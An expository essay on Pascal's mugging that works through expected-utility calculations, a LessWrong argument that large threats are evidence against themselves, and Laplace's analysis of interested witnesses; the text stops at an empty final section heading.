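# Pascal's Mugging and the Argument That a Large Threat Is Evidence Against Itself

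## The mugging and the calculation that says to pay

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. An unarmed stranger asks for a small sum of money and threatens an enormous harm if the victim refuses. In some versions, the stranger instead promises an enormous reward for paying. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but there is still some small probability that the story is true. If the harm is large enough, that probability multiplied by the harm exceeds the value of the money, so the standard theory of rational choice seems to require the victim to pay. Many people find this absurd, and philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

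One reply appeals to the mugger's motives. A mugger who wants money and knows that this kind of victim responds to big numbers will name a big number whether or not the threat is real. On this view, the size of the threat is evidence against it, and a victim who calculates correctly will refuse to pay. Judging this reply requires some probability theory, but first we need to understand the calculation it is meant to overturn.

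### Five dollars or 3^^^^3 lives

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is paid. The stranger is claiming that our world is a computer simulation and that he has access to the far larger world in which it runs.

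The number needs some explaining. It uses a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced for very large integers, in which each additional arrow repeats the operation before it. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows repeat exponentiation:

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 equals 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. This number has vastly more digits than the known universe has atoms, so nobody could write it out in ordinary digits. The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, has one more arrow and equals 3^^^(3^^^3).

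Yudkowsky posed the case as a question about an AI that reasons by a bounded form of Solomonoff induction, a formal simplicity prior that gives a hypothesis a lower initial probability when the shortest computer program that expresses it is longer. But 3^^^^3 takes only six characters to write. A threat can grow enormously while its description hardly grows at all, so a penalty for complexity does little to offset the threat's size. Yudkowsky granted that magic powers from outside the Matrix are a complicated hypothesis and therefore have a tiny probability. But even if that probability is a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

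Yudkowsky offered no solution, but he did not accept the conclusion either. He would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

### Expected utility

The argument for paying comes from expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. A utility is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is by the agent's own standards. To find the expected utility of an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. According to the theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

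The philosophers Hájek and Jackson illustrate this with a coin toss in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Heads pays you $10, tails costs you $1, and you care only about the money. Taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Declining it has an expected utility of 0, so you should take it.

The mugging also needs an unbounded utility function, meaning one with no limit on how good or bad outcomes can be. Each outcome still has a finite value, but a million deaths are a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths, and the badness keeps growing in proportion to the number of deaths. The mugging needs this assumption because a limit on utility would also limit how bad a mugger's threat could be.

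### Bostrom's dialogue

The best-known numbers for the problem come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and demands his wallet, then realises that he has forgotten his gun. He instead offers to bring back double the wallet's value tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines, and he also declines an offer of ten times the value. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his word, and Pascal suggests one chance in a thousand.

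The mugger then offers 2,000 times the wallet's value. If the chance of repayment were still one in a thousand, Pascal would get back twice the wallet's value on average. Pascal replies that a thousandth might be a fair estimate of the chance of getting back 100 livres for the 10 in his wallet, but the chance of getting 20,000 is much lower. He doubts that the mugger even has that much money.

So the mugger offers utility instead of money. Pascal has an unbounded utility function that counts happy days of life, with two days exactly twice as good as one and no discount for risk or delay. The mugger says he is an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the probability that he has these powers at one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks for the probability that he has the powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant.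 Pascal, who has not yet heard the promise, says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16.

The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the two men agree to call 1 util. At a probability of 10^−16, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would have an expected value of 10^−16 × 10^16 = 1 util, the same as the 10 livres. The mugger instead promises 1,000 quadrillion days, which are worth 10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 utils in expectation. After subtracting the 1 util he gives up, Pascal stands to gain 99, which the mugger calls "nearly 100 Utils". Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

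### The general rule

Bostrom's mugger offers a reward and Yudkowsky's threatens a harm, but the same calculation applies to both. Let n be the size of the threatened harm in utils, c the cost of paying, and p the probability that the threat is genuine.

| | Threat genuine (probability p) | Threat empty (probability 1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −c | −c | −c |
| Refuse | −n | 0 | −p × n |

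Paying has the higher expected utility whenever p × n is greater than c, which means whenever n is greater than c/p. This is the naive calculation. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, gives the same rule for the alley, where the wallet is worth 1 util to Pascal: he should accept when the probability times the utility on offer exceeds 1. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* (2025) counts this as the most straightforward application of expected utility theory, in which you multiply your best estimates of the probability and the utility and pay if the product is large enough.

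General scepticism gives very little protection against this rule. Suppose a victim of Yudkowsky's mugger assigns the threat a probability of 10^−100 and values five dollars at a millionth of a life. The threshold c/p is then 10^94 lives, a number with 95 digits. The number 3^^4, with only two arrows, already has more than three trillion digits. However small p is, if it is above zero and does not fall as n grows, some n exceeds the threshold. In Russell's sequel, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him of a gang whose members ask their victims for a probability and then promise a payoff large enough that the product of the two exceeds the value of the wallet.

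Hájek and Jackson extend the reasoning to cases without a mugger. Any passer-by might, with some tiny probability, be the sort of being that Bostrom's mugger claims to be. If a tiny fixed probability of a vast reward is enough reason to hand over your wallet, you should give it to strangers who haven't asked for it.

### How this differs from Pascal's wager

The historical Pascal argued that you should wager for God because salvation has infinite value. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so even a near-atheist who maximises expected utility should take the wager. The argument depends on this infinite value, which also causes much of its trouble. Hájek and Jackson point out that tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected utility, as does a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of leading you to wager. Expected utility theory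 then gives no reason to prefer wagering outright. Another familiar objection is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might reward unbelief, and it is easy to argue that all these infinities cancel.

Neither objection applies directly to the mugging, where every quantity is finite. When Bostrom's Pascal admits doubts about the mathematics of infinity, the mugger replies that his own powers are "strictly finite". A smaller probability of a finite reward is worth less than a larger one, so tossing a coin to decide whether to hand over the wallet has a lower expected value than handing it over. Opposite possibilities also cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. As Yudkowsky noted, any small difference, once multiplied by 3^^^^3, would dominate the decision.

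### What a stranger's word is worth

The p in the naive calculation has to be the victim's probability after hearing the mugger speak. Probability theorists distinguish the prior probability of a hypothesis, which is how likely it is before some piece of evidence comes in, from its posterior probability, which is how likely it is once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is simplest to state in terms of odds, that is, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

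posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that evidence supports a hypothesis only when this ratio is above 1. The evidence counts against the hypothesis when the ratio is below 1.

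Ordinary testimony can have a surprisingly high likelihood ratio. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling a stranger his name. Beforehand, the odds that a given person is called Mark Xu are perhaps 1 to 1,000,000. Afterwards, the stranger would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that Xu's driver's licence shows that name, which implies a likelihood ratio of 20,000,000 to 1. People called Mark Xu nearly always give that name when asked, so the ratio requires people with other names to give it about once in every 20 million times they are asked. This is plausible because few people lie about their names, and those who do have many names to choose from.

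A commenter on Xu's post would have been suspicious if the same person had claimed to be called "Lee Kuan Yew", the name of Singapore's first prime minister. A real Lee Kuan Yew would be just as likely to give his own name, but a joker or an impostor is much more likely to pick a famous name than an obscure one, which makes the denominator of the ratio larger. How far you should believe a speaker therefore depends a good deal on what people tend to say when they aren't telling the truth.

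Let T(n) be the event that the mugger threatens a harm of size n, and H(n) the hypothesis that refusing will cause that harm. The victim needs P(H(n) | T(n)), the probability that the threat is true given that the mugger has made it. Bostrom's mugger insists that his word must count at least a little in his favour, which means that the likelihood ratio is above 1. Bayes' rule does not guarantee that.

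### Two hidden assumptions

The naive calculation replaces P(H(n) | T(n)) with a fixed number p, and so assumes that the probability does not depend on n. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal rejects this assumption while the mugger is still offering money, since he thinks 20,000 livres much less likely to arrive than 100. He accepts it only when the mugger asks for one probability to cover every promise he might make. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) rewrites the dialogue from that question onward. In this version, Pascal refuses to name a probability until he has heard the offer, and the mugger concedes that the content of a promise is new information, which may reasonably lead Pascal to lower his probability. This seems right, and it means that some n is no longer guaranteed to be large enough to justify paying. It does not yet show that Pascal can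 keep his wallet, since a probability can fall as n grows while its product with n keeps rising.

The other assumption, in the top row of the table, is that paying costs c and nothing more, so it carries no risk comparable to the risk of refusing. One of the first commenters on Yudkowsky's post asked why withholding five dollars should make the deaths more likely rather than less. The commenter wrote that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also cause untold suffering in some world outside the simulation, yet nobody avoids those keys for that reason. Hájek and Jackson likewise observe that you might give some credence to the mugger harming you greatly if you do hand over the wallet. Hiller and Hasan imagine a stranger suggesting that somebody else in the alley may be about to reward Pascal for saying no. Because the mugger has drawn his attention to one remote possibility, Pascal has left equally remote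 ones on the other side out of his sum.

Let C(n) be the contrary hypothesis, that paying will cause a harm of size n. If C(n) is exactly as probable as H(n) once the mugger has spoken, the two vast terms cancel, only the cost of paying remains, and the victim should refuse. But if H(n) is even slightly more probable, and the gap does not shrink as n grows, a large enough n restores the case for paying. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought there was clearly such a gap, because people keep their word more often than chance. This is reasonable to believe of people in general, but it is much less clear that it holds for people who demand money and threaten 3^^^^3 lives.

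## The argument from the maximising mugger

In the same thread under *Pascal's Mugging*, another reader answered the commenter who trusted people to keep their word. If the mugger really has powers from outside the Matrix, the reader wrote, he is not a person in the usual sense, and what we know about people may not apply to him. If he has no such powers, he has opened the conversation with "an outrageous profit-motivated lie". Either way, the general honesty of people gives us little reason to trust him.

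*Pascal's Mugging Solved*, a later post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, builds a full argument from the profit motive. It goes further than the claim that large threats are hard to believe. It argues that once a threat is large enough, paying is more likely to lead to the harm than refusing. Two centuries earlier, the French mathematician Laplace had reasoned similarly about a witness who stood to gain by naming the largest number.

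### The four steps

A mugger is "maximizing", in the post's sense, when he tries to name a greater threat than any competitor. If victims followed the naive calculation and paid whenever the threat was large enough, muggers would compete to name the highest practicable number. A high number is therefore a sign that the mugger is maximizing.

Let M be the hypothesis that the mugger is maximising. In the notation of the previous section, the argument runs as follows:

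1. The larger the threat, the more probable it is that the mugger is maximising: P(M | T(n)) rises with n.
2. As n grows without limit, P(M | T(n)) approaches one.
3. As P(M | T(n)) approaches one, the probability that the threat is true, P(H(n) | T(n)), approaches zero.
4. Once P(M | T(n)) is high enough, the contrary claim is the more probable one: P(C(n) | T(n)) is greater than P(H(n) | T(n)).

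Steps 1 and 2 concern only the mugger's motive, and they could be true even if maximisers are rare. Suppose, for example, that 900 out of 1,000 muggers threaten only what they mean to do and the other 100 are maximisers.

| Number of people threatened | Sincere muggers | Maximising muggers | Probability that the mugger is maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 890 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 90 | 99% |

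Only a tenth of these muggers are maximisers, but they make nearly all the large threats. A victim who hears a threat against 1,000 people can be almost sure that he is facing a maximiser.

Step 3 moves from the motive to the truth of the threat. The law of total probability splits the victim's belief into two parts, one for each kind of mugger:

P(H(n) | T(n)) = P(M | T(n)) × P(H(n) | T(n), M) + P(not M | T(n)) × P(H(n) | T(n), not M)

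As the victim becomes certain that the mugger is maximising, the second product shrinks to zero. That leaves P(H(n) | T(n), M), the probability that a maximiser's threat is true. Step 3 therefore also assumes that this probability approaches zero. The reasoning is that a maximiser would name the same number whatever his powers, so the number is not evidence of what he can do. One commenter questioned this assumption, arguing that a mugger could be maximising and still be telling the truth.

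Step 4 adds a hypothesis that is not in the first three steps. The victim now has to compare the danger of refusing with the danger of paying, and according to the post, paying is more dangerous when the threat is large enough.

### The event and the speaker

A further idea supporting these steps is that the victim should ask separately how probable the harm is in itself and how likely the mugger is to be truthful. According to *Pascal's Mugging Solved*, the puzzle seems compelling because it leads us to judge the claim "in abstraction from the fact that the claim is made".

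The separation matters because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, a simplicity prior does little to offset the size of a threat. The post's argument is compatible with this. According to the post, the probability that the mugger is truthful falls continuously as n grows, even if the probability of the harm in itself does not. The victim can then base his scepticism on facts about muggers and what they want, without needing a view about whether the universe has room for 3^^^^3 people.

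One commenter put the idea into symbols, writing P_W for the probability that the mugger's mechanism works and P_T(n) for the probability that he is truthful about a threat of size n. The expected harm of refusing is then P_T(n) × P_W × n. P_W can stay fixed while P_T(n) falls.

### A failed search for evidence

The other supporting idea is that the threat can make the harm less probable than it was before the mugger spoke. The post's example is a number of the form 3^3^3..., as long as a computer could print in a decade. If somebody hands you the printout and says he will cause that much harm, you should think that harm less probable than if you had never seen the printout. The author accepts that people tell the truth more often than they lie, but argues that if you are sure enough that a speaker is lying, "their testimony counts against their claim".

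According to the post, this is counter-intuitive, but the proof is the same as for another counter-intuitive result, that failing to find evidence for a theory is evidence against it. Suppose, for example, that you have lost your keys. There is an even chance that they are in your coat, and a quick search would find them four times out of five if they were there. In ten such cases, the keys are in the coat in five, and the search finds them in four of those. The search fails in the other six cases, and the keys are in the coat in only one of them. A failed search therefore lowers the probability that the keys are in the coat from 1/2 to 1/6.

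The general principle is that the probability you start with must equal the average of the probabilities you might end up with, weighted by how likely you are to end up with each:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

If finding the evidence E would raise the probability of H, then not finding it must lower that probability.

The mugger's threat prompts the victim to look for a reason to believe in the harm, but he finds only the word of a man with a "clear interest in falsehood". The post treats this as a search that found nothing, so P(H(n) | T(n)) is below P(H(n)). By Bayes' rule, this requires a likelihood ratio below 1, so the mugger must be less likely to make the threat if it is true than if it is false.

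A commenter asked why anything the mugger says should affect how dangerous the conversation is, since a truly powerful being would be just as dangerous if it had made no threat. The author replied that this was formally the same as asking why a failure to confirm a theory should be evidence against it.

### Harm if you refuse, harm if you pay

Many readers wrongly assumed the post's only point was that belief should fall faster than people had thought. One of them later tried to summarise the post using three events: A, the threatened harm does not happen; B, refusing triggers it; and C, paying triggers it or something worse. As the threat grows, B and C both become less probable, but C "begins to dominate" B.

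The author accepted the summary and added that it was crucial to see why C comes to dominate. The author's reason was that a large enough threat is evidence against the threatened event. Event B is the hypothesis H(n) and event C is the hypothesis C(n), apart from the words "or worse". So the author claims that both probabilities shrink, but that the probability of H(n) shrinks further.

The author explains why a victim should take C(n) seriously at all by comparing it to the rival gods that Pascal left out of his wager. The author also describes a "point of inflection", the size of threat at which the mugger's words change from evidence for the harm to evidence against it. On this account, small threats are ordinary testimony and deserve some belief.

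Another reader objected that a being from outside our world might have its own reasons for naming a vast number, such as settling a bet over the creation and destruction of classes of universes. The author replied that such reasons cancel out, as the opposing gods do in Pascal's wager, because we know nothing about them. But we do know something about the wish to name the highest number, so that motive should affect the victim's beliefs.

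A reader also asked what the victim should do if the mugger "tears the sky asunder". The author replied that the victim should then believe the mugger more, but that the argument is about the force of the claim itself. However impressive the display, past some point a larger threat should still make the victim believe it less.

Some commenters were more interested in the problem without a mugger. An AI that generates its own hypotheses might come up with one in which its choice affects 3^^^^3 people, and it would then have no speaker whose motives it could question. The author had "intended nothing more than to solve the literal interpretation", in which somebody makes a threat.

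### The full decision rule

The naive calculation must now also account for C(n). We assume that H(n) and C(n) are not both true, with n and c defined as before.

| | H(n) true: refusing causes the harm | C(n) true: paying causes the harm | Neither true | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −c | −c − n | −c | −c − n × P(C(n) \| T(n)) |
| Refuse | −n | 0 | 0 | −n × P(H(n) \| T(n)) |

Paying has the higher expected utility only if

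n × [P(H(n) | T(n)) − P(C(n) | T(n))] > c

The naive rule is the special case in which P(C(n) | T(n)) is zero. The full rule assumes that the harm from paying would be the same size as the harm from refusing. If the victim also fears that paying could cause "something worse", as in the commenter's summary, he has to multiply each harm by its own probability.

Suppose the threat is 1,000,000 utils and the wallet is worth 1 util. If the probability of H(n) is three in a million and that of C(n) is one in a million, the left-hand side is 2 and the victim should pay. If both probabilities are one in a million, it is 0 and he should refuse. If H(n) is one in a million and C(n) is three in a million, it is −2. He should then refuse even if the wallet were worth nothing to him, and he would give up as much as 2 utils to avoid handing it over.

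A victim can therefore be right to refuse in two situations. In the first, H(n) is more probable than C(n), but the difference in probability multiplied by n is no more than c. In the second, C(n) is at least as probable as H(n), and increasing n cannot make paying worthwhile as long as that remains true.

### Discount, cap, counter-evidence and reversal

The argument from the maximising mugger conflates four claims about what the victim should believe. They have different consequences, so it helps to name each one.

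| Claim | What it says | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger threats are less credible | P(H(n) \| T(n)) falls as n grows |
| Cap | The expected harm from refusing never passes a fixed limit K | n × P(H(n) \| T(n)) < K for every n |
| Counter-evidence | Hearing the threat makes the harm less probable than before | P(H(n) \| T(n)) < P(H(n)) |
| Reversal | After the threat, paying is more likely than refusing to cause the harm | P(C(n) \| T(n)) > P(H(n) \| T(n)) |

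Giving larger threats lower probabilities does not necessarily cap their expected harm. Suppose two victims both give a threat of 100 utils a probability of 1 in 10,000, and both believe larger threats less. Each time the threat grows a hundredfold, the slow doubter divides his probability by 10 and the fast doubter divides his by 100. These figures are invented, and for simplicity both victims give C(n) a probability of zero.

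| Threat n | Slow doubter's probability | n × probability | Fast doubter's probability | n × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000,000,000 | 0.01 |

The slow doubter's probability approaches zero, as step 3 requires, but his expected loss from refusing still grows tenfold with every row. By the last row he should hand over a wallet worth 1 util. The fast doubter's expected loss never rises above 0.01 utils, so he keeps his wallet however large the threat becomes. A cap on expected loss guarantees a victim's safety only if it is no higher than the mugger's demand. If the victim's expected loss can approach but never reach 50 utils, he can refuse any demand for 50 utils or more,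 but he may still have to hand over 1 util.

The commenter who wrote the expected harm as P_T(n) × P_W × n made the same point about the post. As n grows, P_T(n) goes to zero and n goes to infinity, but that alone doesn't determine what happens to their product. The commenter wrote that justifying a refusal would require an upper bound on the product, and the post does not supply one. Another critic agreed that a threat against 3^^^3 people is much less credible than a threat against one, but "just not 3^^^3 times less likely".

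Counter-evidence does not cap the expected harm either. If hearing a threat of any size cut the probability of the harm from two in a trillion to one in a trillion, every threat would be evidence against itself, but a threat of 10 trillion utils would still carry an expected harm of 10 utils. A discount also does not imply counter-evidence. A threat against 1,000 people may be less credible than a threat against ten, even if each makes the harm it describes more probable.

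The author intends steps 1 to 3 to establish the discount. In steps 1 and 2, the author argues that large threats probably come from maximisers, and in step 3 concludes that these threats are probably false. None of the four steps is about how fast the probability falls, so none is meant to establish a cap. Counter-evidence comes from the comparison with a failed search, which is not in the numbered list but which the author uses to get from step 3 to step 4, the reversal.

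The author meant the argument to rest on the reversal. When a critic said that the hard part was finding explicit rules that make confidence fall faster than the claimed reward rises, the author replied that this was the usual argument, and that the post instead argued that "the confidence falls below its contrary". If that is right, the left-hand side of the decision rule is negative for every large enough threat, and the victim can refuse without knowing how fast his belief in H(n) falls. But a threat is evidence against H(n) if it makes H(n) less probable than it was before, while reversal requires H(n) to be less probable than C(n). Suppose a threat cuts the probability of H(n) from four in a million to two in a million and leaves C(n) at one in a million. The threat has counted against itself, but refusing is still twice as likely as paying to cause the harm.

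## Laplace's witness who has an interest in the largest number

Pierre-Simon Laplace used a very similar argument against the original Pascal's wager, and he did the arithmetic that the LessWrong post leaves out. His *Essai philosophique sur les probabilités* (*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, 1814) has a chapter on testimony. In most of its examples, someone draws a number or a ball from an urn, a witness announces the result, and we have to work out how much to believe the witness. The examples are simple enough that we can see which of the four claims (discount, cap, counter-evidence and reversal) follow from a liar's interest in a large number.

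### The wager in Craig's version

Laplace was answering John Craig, a mathematician who had put Pascal's wager into geometrical form in 1699. In Laplace's summary, witnesses report that God has promised infinitely many happy lives to anyone who does a certain thing. Even weak evidence is then enough reason to do it, as long as the probability is not infinitely small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* finds the same condition in Pascal's text, where the argument works for any probability that is neither zero nor infinitesimal (smaller than every positive real number).

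Craig's proof, available in French as *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne* (Craig, 2011), begins with a rule for valuing a gamble between two prizes. If the odds are r to 1 against winning the larger prize, Craig puts the value of the gamble at

(larger prize + smaller prize) / (r + 1)

The usual expected value would multiply the smaller prize by r, but the value is infinite either way, because eternal happiness is infinite and r is finite. Craig concluded that people who work harder for happiness in this life than for happiness in the next are mad.

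The proof works only if r stays finite no matter how much the witnesses promise. Craig had studied how testimony loses credibility, and calculated that the written history of Christ would lose all its probability 3,150 years after Christ's birth. But he considered only how many people pass a story on, how far it travels and how long it takes. He ignored other causes of doubt, partly because he thought them tiny. In his calculation, therefore, how much a story promises had no effect on its credibility.

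Laplace observed that if Craig were right, we would have to obey the witnesses precisely because they exaggerate without limit, which offends common sense. He argued that the exaggeration itself makes their testimony less probable, and he used his urns to show by how much.

### Number 79

Suppose an urn holds 1,000 numbers and somebody draws one. A witness announces that it is number 79. We know from experience that this witness deceives one time in ten. Laplace compares the two ways in which the announcement could have come about:

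- **The witness is truthful.** Number 79 came out, which had a probability of 1/1,000, and the witness told the truth, which had a probability of 9/10. Together these give 9/10,000.
- **The witness is lying.** Some other number came out (999/1,000), the witness chose to deceive (1/10), and he picked 79 from the 999 wrong numbers (1/999). Together these give 1/10,000.

The first is nine times as probable as the second, so the probability that 79 came out is 9/10. This is the witness's rate of truthfulness, which Laplace calls his veracity. Number 79 was very unlikely to come out, but a liar was also very unlikely to choose it, and the two effects cancel. Strangers can believe Mark Xu about his name for much the same reason.

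*De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of Laplace's technical treatise on probability, gives a general formula that allows for honest mistakes as well as lies. If a witness is honest nine times in ten and sees correctly nine times in ten, the probability that the number he reports was drawn is about 0.81 for any large urn.

If promises of happy lives worked like this, Craig's argument would still hold. We would believe a promise of a million lives as readily as a promise of ten, and a promise's expected value would grow in proportion to the number of lives promised.

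### A liar with a favourite number

Laplace next supposes that the witness has something to gain from number 79, perhaps because he has staked a lot of money on it. When he lies, he no longer picks a wrong number at random. Suppose he picks 79 one time in nine. The probability of a false announcement of 79 is then

999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/9 = 111/10,000

The probability of a true announcement is still 9/10,000, so the probability that 79 came out is 9/(9 + 111) = 9/120, or 7.5%. Laplace notes that the same interest also makes the witness more likely to tell the truth if 79 does come out. Even if he were certain to do so, the probability would rise only to 10/121, or about 8.3%.

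A liar may also have no choice about what to say. Suppose the urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the witness announces white. Drawing the white ball was exactly as unlikely as drawing number 79, but anyone who lies about a black ball has to say "white". The probability that the white ball was drawn is 9/1,008, or about 0.9%. With a million balls, only one of them white, it falls to 9/1,000,008.

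Laplace did not write down a formula for a witness with a favourite number. In the technical treatise, he remarked that it would be very difficult to get all of a liar's motives into one. But the simple case follows directly from his method. Let N be the number of possibilities in the urn, p the witness's veracity, q = 1 − p the probability that he deceives, and f the probability that a deceiver picks the number in question. Then

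P(the number came out | the witness announces it) = p / (p + (N − 1) × q × f)

The prior odds are 1 to N − 1, and the likelihood ratio is p/(q × f). With N = 1,000 and p = 0.9, a liar's preference has the following effect.

| How often a liar picks this number | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it came out |
|---|---|---|
| One time in 999 (no preference) | 8,991 | 90% |
| One time in nine | 81 | 7.5% |
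| Every second time | 18 | 1.8% |
| Every time | 9 | 0.9% |

The prior probability is 0.1% in every row, so the announcement is always evidence for the number. The evidence gets much weaker as liars become more likely to name that number.

McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, worked through a modern example with 100 lottery tickets. The witness's brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened to hurt her if she does not announce it. If ticket 1 wins, she will say so 85% of the time. If another ticket wins, she will tell the truth 75% of the time, and 40% of her lies will name ticket 1. Before she speaks, the probability that she will tell the truth is 0.751. If she announces ticket 1, the probability that she is telling the truth falls to 0.079, but the probability that ticket 1 won rises from 0.01 to the same 0.079. If she instead names another ticket, against her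 own interest, the probability that it won rises from 0.01 to about 0.83.

After the witness names a ticket as the winner, the probability that she told the truth must equal the probability that the ticket she named won, because she told the truth exactly when that ticket won. When she names her brother's ticket, the first probability falls and the second rises until they are equal. So we can trust a witness much less after hearing her claim and still believe the claim more than we did before.

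### The highest number in the urn

Laplace could now answer Pascal and Craig. He imagines a witness who has a great interest in announcing the highest number in the urn and supposes that, when he lies, he names it half the time. Setting f = 1/2 gives

P(the highest number came out | the witness announces it) = p / (p + (N − 1)q/2)

For 1,000 numbers and a witness who deceives one time in ten, this is 0.9/(0.9 + 49.95), or about 0.0177. Laplace does not give this expression. He says only that the probability is smaller than

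1 / (1 + Nq/2)

In this example, his bound is 1/51, or about 0.0196. But it is not valid for every urn. The exact probability is below the bound when

p(1 + Nq/2) < p + (N − 1)q/2

and this simplifies to Nq > 1. With the same witness and only five numbers in the urn, Nq is 0.5. The exact probability is then about 0.82, slightly above Laplace's bound of 0.80. The exception does not affect his argument, which is about very large urns.

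Laplace applies the result to the wager by letting the numbers in the urn stand for the possible numbers of happy lives. There are infinitely many, and lying witnesses have the strongest possible interest in promising eternity, so the probability that their testimony is true becomes infinitely small. Multiplying this probability by the infinite number of lives, he says, removes infinity from the product and destroys Pascal's argument.

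Modern probability theory does not allow a draw from infinitely many equally likely numbers, because their probabilities would add up to infinity if each were positive and to zero if each were zero. But we can calculate the product for ever larger finite urns and see what it approaches. The table assumes a veracity of 0.9 and compares a liar who names the highest number half the time with a liar who has no preference.

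| Lives promised (N) | Belief in the interested witness | N × belief | N × belief, witness with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 6.7 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 15.4 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 17.7 | 900 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000018 | 18.0 | 900,000 |

The third column approaches 18 but never reaches it. In general, the limit is 2p/q, where p is the witness's veracity and q is the probability that he deceives. This limit is not in Laplace's text, but it makes precise his claim that the infinity disappears and leaves a finite value. The argument therefore supports both the discount and the cap.

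### The announcement is still evidence

Laplace's urn example does not support the argument that a large threat is evidence against itself, because the witness's announcement makes the highest number more likely. Before he speaks, the probability that the highest of the 1,000 numbers was drawn is 0.001. After he announces it, the probability is about 0.018, almost eighteen times as high. The announcement seems to count against the highest number only when we compare 0.018 with the 0.9 we would have given an ordinary witness.

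Laplace knew that testimony can make a claim less probable. His example is an urn with two numbers and a witness who tells the truth four times in ten. The probability that number 1 was drawn starts at 1/2 and falls to 4/10 when the witness announces it, because he lies more often than he tells the truth. With three numbers, Laplace adds, a witness with no preference among them makes the number he announces more probable if he tells the truth more than one time in three.

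The same threshold applies to the witness who likes high numbers. In the urn with three numbers, a liar has two wrong answers and picks each half the time. Laplace's interested liar also names the highest number half the time, however many numbers there are. For an urn of three or more numbers, his announcing the highest number therefore makes it less probable only if he tells the truth less than a third of the time. If he tells the truth three times in ten, the probability of the highest of 1,000 numbers falls from 0.001 to about 0.00086.

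The size of the urn does not affect this threshold. In Laplace's model, a larger promise lowers the prior probability but leaves the likelihood ratio at 18, so if a witness's testimony is evidence for a promise of ten lives, it is also evidence for a promise of ten million. *Pascal's Mugging Solved* claims that there is a "point of inflection" beyond which a threat counts against itself. To get one in this model, it would need the extra assumption that muggers are less truthful the more they promise.

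Elsewhere in the chapter, Laplace writes that people who support their claims with stories that break the laws of nature weaken the belief they are trying to inspire, unless they have an immense amount of testimony. He reasons that such stories make it very probable that the people telling them are mistaken or lying. This loss of trust affects the other things these people want us to believe. It does not follow that telling the story makes the story itself less probable.

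Laplace's reply has no counterpart to reversal either. In his urn example, the witness's number was either drawn or not, and nobody suffers for believing him. Reversal would need a second hypothesis, such as a God who punishes people for doing what the witnesses ask, and Laplace does not introduce one.

### Eighteen lives for the price of one

Without a reversal, the case for refusing depends on how the capped value compares with the stake. Pascal counted the stake as one life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he reasoned that a gambler with an even chance ought to stake one life to win three. By that standard, Laplace's example does not justify refusing. With a witness who deceives one time in ten, a promise of 1,000 lives is worth 17.7 lives in expectation, far more than the one life staked. Laplace's argument removes the infinite value on which Pascal and Craig relied, but the expected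 value still favors wagering.

If we make Laplace's witness less reliable, the expected value of the promise falls below one life only when his veracity is below 1/3, which is also the threshold below which his word is evidence against what he says. The thresholds match because the highest number in an urn of N has a prior probability of 1/N, so a promise of N lives is worth exactly one life before anybody testifies. Testimony that supports the promise raises its value above one life, and testimony that counts against it lowers it.

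The comparison between the urn and the wager is also odd, because somebody has certainly drawn a number from the urn. If that number were the number of lives on offer, we would still expect about 500 lives from an urn of 1,000 numbers if the witness lied, and about 509 once we include the chance that he is telling the truth. Laplace's calculation makes sense only if a false promise is worth nothing.

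### Where the cap comes from

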